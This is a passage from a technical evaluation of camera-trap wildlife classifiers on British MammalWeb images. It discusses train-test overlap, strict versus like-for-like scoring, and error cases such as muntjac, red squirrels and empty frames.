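The OOD test uses images from MammalWeb, a British project in which volunteers set up cameras and upload the results. Fergus hand-checked the labels of 21,640 images, which covered 14 species and empty scenes. Exact copies of 1,039 MammalWeb images were in the training archive, 954 of them in the training set, although the two collections had seemed separate. He removed every sequence that contained a copied image, which left 20,212 images.

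The copies came from 25 of the 51 known contributors. Those contributors' remaining images may show the same places as training images, so the study also reports results for the other 26 contributors alone, a stricter subset of only 1,850 images.

The models use different lists of species, so the study scores them in two ways. Under the strict score, only the exact species counts as correct, while the like-for-like score also counts the coarser groups that DeepFaune uses, such as "squirrel" for a grey squirrel. Version 1.3 of DeepFaune-UK uses the same training data and method as version 1.2 but starts from a newer DeepFaune model.

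| Model | Strict | Like-for-like | Like-for-like, 26 contributors |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFaune-UK v1.2 | 88.8% | 88.8% | 90.5% |
| DeepFaune-UK v1.3 | 90.6% | 90.6% | 90.6% |
| DeepFaune v1.5.0 | 56.5% | 91.4% | 89.9% |
| SpeciesNet | 59.0% | 73.4% | 79.1% |

Fine-tuning DeepFaune on British images raised its strict score by over 30 points, but the like-for-like score shows that this gain came mainly from adding labels for animals the model could usually recognize already.

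Overlap seems to have inflated the scores only slightly. Removing the copies lowered version 1.2's score on the strict measure by only 0.6 points, from 89.4%. SpeciesNet's score also fell, by 1.5 points, so the removed images may simply have been easier. Version 1.2 also did slightly better on the 26 contributors without known overlap than on the full set.

DeepFaune beats version 1.2 by 2.6 points on the like-for-like score, but the certainty of that lead depends on what is resampled. Resampling sequences gives an interval of 1.8 to 3.3 points, entirely in DeepFaune's favor. Resampling contributors, which is closer to resampling places, gives −0.2 to 4.6, so the order could be reversed with other volunteers. It also widens the interval for DeepFaune's strict score from 55–58% to 40–72%. A likely reason is that DeepFaune has almost no chance of an exact answer for a contributor whose garden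 is full of squirrels, but many chances for one whose wood is full of roe deer.

#### Where DeepFaune-UK failed

Version 1.2 had a macro F1 of 99.1 on test crops from the training archive and a like-for-like macro F1 of 85.0 on MammalWeb. More than 6 points of this drop come from three images of muntjac, a small deer. The model recognized none of them, so muntjac scored zero, and macro F1 gives each of the 14 species equal weight regardless of how many images it has.

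There is more evidence for other errors. Version 1.2 labelled 407 roe deer, 7.6% of the total, as fallow deer, which don't occur in the test. Version 1.3 reduced this to 126 but labelled 203 roe deer as muntjac, up from 42 in version 1.2.

Both versions reported an animal in the same 848 of the 2,857 empty images. These errors begin when MegaDetector marks a patch of bark or leaves as an animal. The classifier then has to pick a species because it has no class for "nothing". Clarfeld and colleagues trained their model with a separate class for such false detections, and it recognized 92% of them in its test. DeepFaune-SSA also has no class for "nothing". Every image in the African test is labelled with an animal, so the model's 90% accuracy there doesn't show how often it would report an animal in an empty image.

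The squirrel results show that a high ID score can be a poor guide to performance on a rare species. On crops from the training archive, the F1 was 0.99 for both red and grey squirrels. MammalWeb had three images of red squirrels, and both versions classified all three as grey. The images come from one sequence, so the three errors are little more than a single mistake, but a trap that relied on either version to catch only grey squirrels would have caught a protected red squirrel.

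### What "held out" means after pretraining

Researchers can check for copies only in images they have. In both studies, Fergus compared the test images with his own archive. In the British study he looked only for identical files, so he would have missed a resized copy. In the African study he also searched for near-duplicates. Neither search covered the images used to pretrain parts of the system.

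One such part is the backbone, the large network that turns an image into features before a small final layer names the species. The backbone here is DINOv2 or DINOv3, which Meta trained on huge collections of unlabelled images. MammalWeb's expert-labelled images and the LILA BC collections are public, so Meta may have trained the backbones on some of them. Only some of MegaDetector's training images are public, and Fergus did not check whether SpeciesNet's overlap with the test images. An overlap would have raised SpeciesNet's score, so it can't explain why the score was low, but SpeciesNet could be even less accurate on a project absent from its training data.

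Overlap between training and test images matters more if the model also learned the labels. SpeciesNet could have learned directly that a certain test picture shows an aardvark. A backbone trained on the same picture without its label could not have learned that, but its features might suit the picture unusually well. The WILDS tests with unlabelled images from the test sites showed that this can help.

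*Standing on Open Shoulders* also retrained the classifier on a random tenth of its crops, about 150 per class. The macro F1 on MammalWeb was 83.8, compared with 83.9 for the same method with all 42,719 crops. This fits the study's view that the model's ability to cope with new places comes largely from the pretrained weights, which nobody can check, and that the British images mainly taught it which names to use. The result doesn't mean that variety is unimportant, because a random tenth of the crops still includes many of the cameras.

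BioCLIP 2 did badly at many of the 546 camera traps in *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, even though it was pretrained on a large collection of species photographs.

The British study addresses this problem by removing known copies and reporting results on the stricter subset, though it states that even this subset may not be fully independent. It also discloses that Fergus used the test data to choose a detector, selecting MegaDetector because it found 97% of the animals in the MammalWeb images, compared with 84% for the other detector. Such a choice can favour the final system even if no test images are used in training.

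For a general chatbot, it is even harder to check whether the test photographs were left out of training. In *Is conservation AI ready?*, Paez Salamanca (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on 10,000 public iNaturalist photographs of vertebrate species that occur in Colombia. iNaturalist shows each photograph next to its species name. For species with few public photographs, the predicted accuracy was 41% for mammals and between 6% and 12% for most other groups. It rose with the number of photographs. The model may have learned the species with more photographs better because it had more examples, or it may have trained on more of their test photographs. OpenAI doesn't publish the training data, so Paez Salamanca treats the number of photographs only as a measure of how visible a species is online.

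New, unpublished images avoid this uncertainty. Paez Salamanca describes camera traps that a Colombian organization set up in May 2026. They photographed a small mammal that ChatGPT identified as a cacomistle, which lives from southern Mexico to Panama but not in Colombia. One image is little evidence of accuracy, but a few thousand from many cameras, labeled by experts, would make a clean test until someone published them and the next model trained on them.
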